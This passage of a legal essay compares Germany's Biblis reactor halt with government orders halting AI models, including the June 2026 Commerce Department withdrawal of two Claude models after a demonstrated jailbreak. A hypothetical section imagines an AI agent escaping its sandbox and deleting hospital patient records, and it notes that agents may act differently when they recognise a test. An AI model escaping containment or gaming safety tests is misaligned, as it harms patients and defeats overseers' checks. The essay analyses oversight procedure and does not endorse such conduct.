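EU law differs most from German law in the effect of filing a suit. An action against the Commission in the EU courts does not suspend the challenged measure. The provider has to apply separately for suspension and normally has to show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost revenue is seldom enough. A provider therefore could not free itself temporarily by filing a suit, as RWE did. If a national authority issued the order, national law determines whether a suit suspends it.

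The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, moves the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and expands the AI Office's enforcement role, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until the postponed duties apply, a national authority can base an order under Article 79 on breaches of fewer requirements. Shifting enforcement to Brussels could make it easier to tell who decided on a halt. But in its notes on the 2025 proposal, the Council of the EU expected national authorities to help the Commission, for instance with on-site investigations, so a dispute like the one between Hesse and Berlin is still possible.

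### The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

The United States had no law written for emergency orders to halt AI systems. Adam Conner calls what developed instead a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the title of an October article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and notes that the administration has not published its framework. The government took two models off the market on 12 June, ten days after an executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

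At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (law professor Alan Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

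The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had used an "is informed" letter, with which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to control chip sales to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

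It is doubtful whether either ground covers a chatbot. Someone who uses Claude over the internet receives answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. Mayer Brown points out that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Rozenshtein still found the legal framework plausible on its face, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, replies that Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

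Everyone agreed that Hesse's ministry had the authority to stop a reactor, but in the American case the department's legal authority was in question. It is also unclear who made the decision. Lutnick signed the letter, but on 18 June four members of the House wrote to ask him who in the administration would decide whether to restore access. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology.

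The government had a better case than Hesse about the danger but did not set it out. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The explanation came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make the model usable as a cyber weapon. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

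A demonstrated jailbreak is the kind of specific weakness that Hesse's ministry never named. If Lutnick had described the jailbreak and his department's tests of it, he would have tied the order to Fable. He would still have had to explain why the order also covered Mythos and why it left out other companies' models. Spencer Fane reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reproduced the same results in Anthropic's tests. The government could reasonably have replied that a jailbreak does more damage in a more capable model, but it would have needed evidence of what Fable could do that the others could not.

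Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a hearing. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the letter as coming without warning. According to Sacks, the administration had first asked the company to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. If he is right, Anthropic had more of a chance to respond than RWE did. But a demand for a fix is a hearing only if officials also explain what they intend to do and why, and consider the answer. In such a hearing, Anthropic could have told the department in a few minutes that an order written to restrict foreigners would halt both models worldwide.

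The process that followed was closer to a proper hearing. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the two sides held intense daily talks. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos again on 26 June, after his department had evaluated the risks and he had found the safeguards appropriate. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases, and a testing centre within the Commerce Department had checked the company's safeguards.

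The company's evidence therefore seems to have changed the decision, which Hesse's officials thought impossible in 2011. But the talks were also a negotiation. Anthropic had to promise to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and it offered access to new models before release. A company whose main products are switched off cannot easily refuse such terms, and a hearing is not supposed to be used to obtain them.

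The order was also weak because it applied "until further notice", with no conditions for lifting it, and because the department did not start with a milder version. Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the ban on Mythos, which it could have done on the first day. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back, again without giving criteria.

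Anthropic had few ways to stop the order. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, a company can appeal within 45 days to an under secretary, who decides whether to hold an informal hearing. The measure stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it. The rules do not exclude "is informed" letters, so Anthropic could apparently have appealed, but the under secretary would have had to overrule the secretary, who had signed the order.

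The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger must therefore argue that the department violated the Constitution or acted outside its powers. A customer, Legion LegalTech, made the second argument when it sued on 23 June, as The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown reported. The controls ended a week later. In Germany, RWE could still obtain a court declaration after the Biblis order expired. US federal courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order has ended, but the government reserved a right to reimpose the controls, which gives a claimant an argument for continuing.

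### A US judgment on similar errors

On 27 August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced that the company was a supply chain risk, after it refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using its products. The case was largely about freedom of speech, and the court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. But in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court also examined how the government had reached its decision, and found much the same faults as the Hessian judges.

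The government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting and had shown no urgency. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the court found no evidence that anyone had looked for one. Officials wrote the factual justification one business day after Hegseth ordered the result.

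The case also shows how a hearing can correct factual mistakes. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. The company has no access to its models once they are running on the department's systems, and the government no longer disputed this in court. The judge wrote that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked.

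The US government argued that the procedural errors were harmless, partly because Hegseth was committed to his course. Hesse's officials had said in 2011 that the German federal government was similarly committed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California answered that a committed official might still have changed his mind with better information. The court treated an error as harmless only if the error clearly had no bearing on the decision, a test close to section 46 of the German administrative procedure acts. The judgment does not cover the June controls, which rest on another statute, but it makes it harder to dismiss Germany's insistence on hearings as a local oddity.

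### Halting a whole class of models after one incident

The closest parallel to the moratorium would be an order against many companies after an accident at one of them. Suppose one company's AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, escapes the sealed environment meant to contain it and deletes patient records at two hospitals. Eleven other companies offer similar agents, and a regulator with the power to halt them wants to act that evening.

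The regulator's first draft requires every company to stop its agents for three months if its model took more than a certain amount of computing power to train. The reason given is that the incident calls for a new assessment of advanced AI. The draft resembles the Biblis order, but uses computing power as the criterion instead of the reactors' age. Computing power may well correlate with danger, but it does not explain why the sandbox failed.

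By midnight, engineers have found a flaw in the sandbox software, and company filings show that seven of the other eleven providers use the same version. The regulator can now write to the eight companies concerned. Each order would have to contain roughly the following:

1. The agent escaped through this flaw. Your service runs the same software, so your agent could escape in the same way.
2. The government has called for a general halt. We have examined your case ourselves and reached our own decision.
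3. You must stop your agent from working unsupervised. You may continue to offer it where a person approves each step.
4. We considered cutting the agent off from the internet instead. That would not be enough, because the flaw also opens a customer's internal network.
5. The order ends when you show us that you have repaired the flaw, and in any case after 14 days.
6. We have not heard you first, because another agent could escape tonight. We will hear you at ten tomorrow morning and confirm, change or lift the order by the evening.
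7. The order applies at once, even if you challenge it, because a suspension would leave the flaw open. You can ask the court to suspend it.

The whole text fits on a page. Most of it depends on the technical work of finding out what went wrong and who else has the same problem. The four companies with different software would receive a request to test it, but no order to halt.

The regulator's task is much harder if nobody can find the cause. The software may have been sound and the agent capable enough to get out anyway, in which case competitors' agents may be as well. The regulator would then suspect a danger but have no defect to cite. In line with the test that Schulze proposed for reactors, it could still cite the event and the fact that no provider has shown that its own agent would stay inside the same sandbox when given the same task.

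A regulator of AI can have the danger tested directly, which Hesse's ministry could not do. A company can give a copy of its agent the same task in a sealed laboratory and see what happens, but nobody could expose a reactor to a tsunami as a test. The regulator could halt all twelve services for 48 hours, require each company to run the test, and let the services that pass restart. The Hessian court might have accepted such an order if new knowledge counts as a changed situation. The order would fail on Ossenbühl's narrow reading, since nobody could yet call an escape probable. A pass would also be only limited evidence of safety, because an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

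Under the EU rules, the Commission would have to address each model provider separately. This takes more work than making a single announcement, but it makes it harder to overlook differences between the companies.

### Whether there is time for procedure

One objection is that none of this suits a real emergency. Criminals can use a jailbreak within minutes of its publication, so ten working days for comments would be far too long. An official who fears losing in court may also hesitate, and the delay could do far more harm than the loss of a few weeks of a company's revenue.

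EU law already lets an authority act first and hear the affected party afterwards, and German law has an exception for urgent cases that Hesse never invoked. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that officials may freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets without notice, because the group would otherwise move the money. In each system the authority must claim that the matter is urgent, and the claim must be true. Hesse could not credibly have claimed urgency. Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Claude, which does not suggest that he expected imminent sabotage.

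Officials who know enough to stop a model can write down what they know in a few sentences. This takes less time than holding a hearing, so urgency is a poor excuse for leaving out reasons. Secrecy is a better excuse, because a description of a jailbreak could teach others to use it, but an "is informed" letter is private, and the company has to learn about the fault to repair it. Under the bureau's rules, the government may also show classified evidence to a judge alone.

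The objection is partly right. If an authority has only an unconfirmed report, but trusts the source and has good reason to believe the report, it should be able to stop the model for a day or two, provided it states that basis and sets a time to review the order. Courts would have to judge such an order by what officials could have known when they issued it. The Biblis judgments do not support a three-month halt on the same evidence.

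The risk of losing in court is also smaller than it looks to ministry officials. Hesse's orders achieved their purpose, and the courts declared them unlawful almost two years later. Damages would be the more serious deterrent, but an authority can limit them by reviewing its order early.

### How far the comparison holds

The Biblis judgments apply German administrative law, under which courts examine closely whether an authority has used its discretion. An American court may be more willing to accept a cabinet secretary's judgment on national security, even a poorly explained one. The rules on damages also differ. The US government has not accepted liability for harm caused by its officials' policy choices, so Anthropic would have found it hard to recover the revenue it lost in June even if the order was unlawful. The German duty to challenge an order before claiming damages matters much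 less where damages are unlikely.

RWE also had a licence for each reactor, and much of the Hessian court's reasoning depends on the protection a licence gives. AI companies generally need no licence to release a model, so a government takes less away from them when it intervenes. That is a reason for a wider power to halt. But licensing also produces a record of what the authority has examined and accepted, and the Hessian judges used that record as a baseline when they asked what had changed since. Most models have no such baseline. Fable and Mythos have had something like one since June, because the Commerce Department has tested their safeguards. If the department reimposes the controls, it would be fair to ask what is new.

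Reactors and AI models differ less in how fast they can be halted than in how fast they can restart. Biblis A was off the grid nine and a half hours after the fax arrived, and Anthropic also needed a few hours. But a reactor needs days to restart, while a model can return almost at once. A two-day halt is therefore a realistic option for a model, and an authority that chooses three months has more to explain than Hesse did.

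A model cannot be halted once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then run a copy, and the developer loses control, as Joe Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. An order against the developer could do little more than stop further downloads from its own site. Under German law, such an order might fail simply because it is not suited to its purpose.

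Halting an AI system can also create dangers. When Biblis stopped, other power stations supplied the electricity. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that when Anthropic withdrew its models, security teams, including partners abroad, lost tools they had used to find weaknesses in their own systems. The Hessian court weighed a company's rights against public safety. With an AI model, public safety may be at stake on both sides, and the authority does not have to hear the people who depend on the model.
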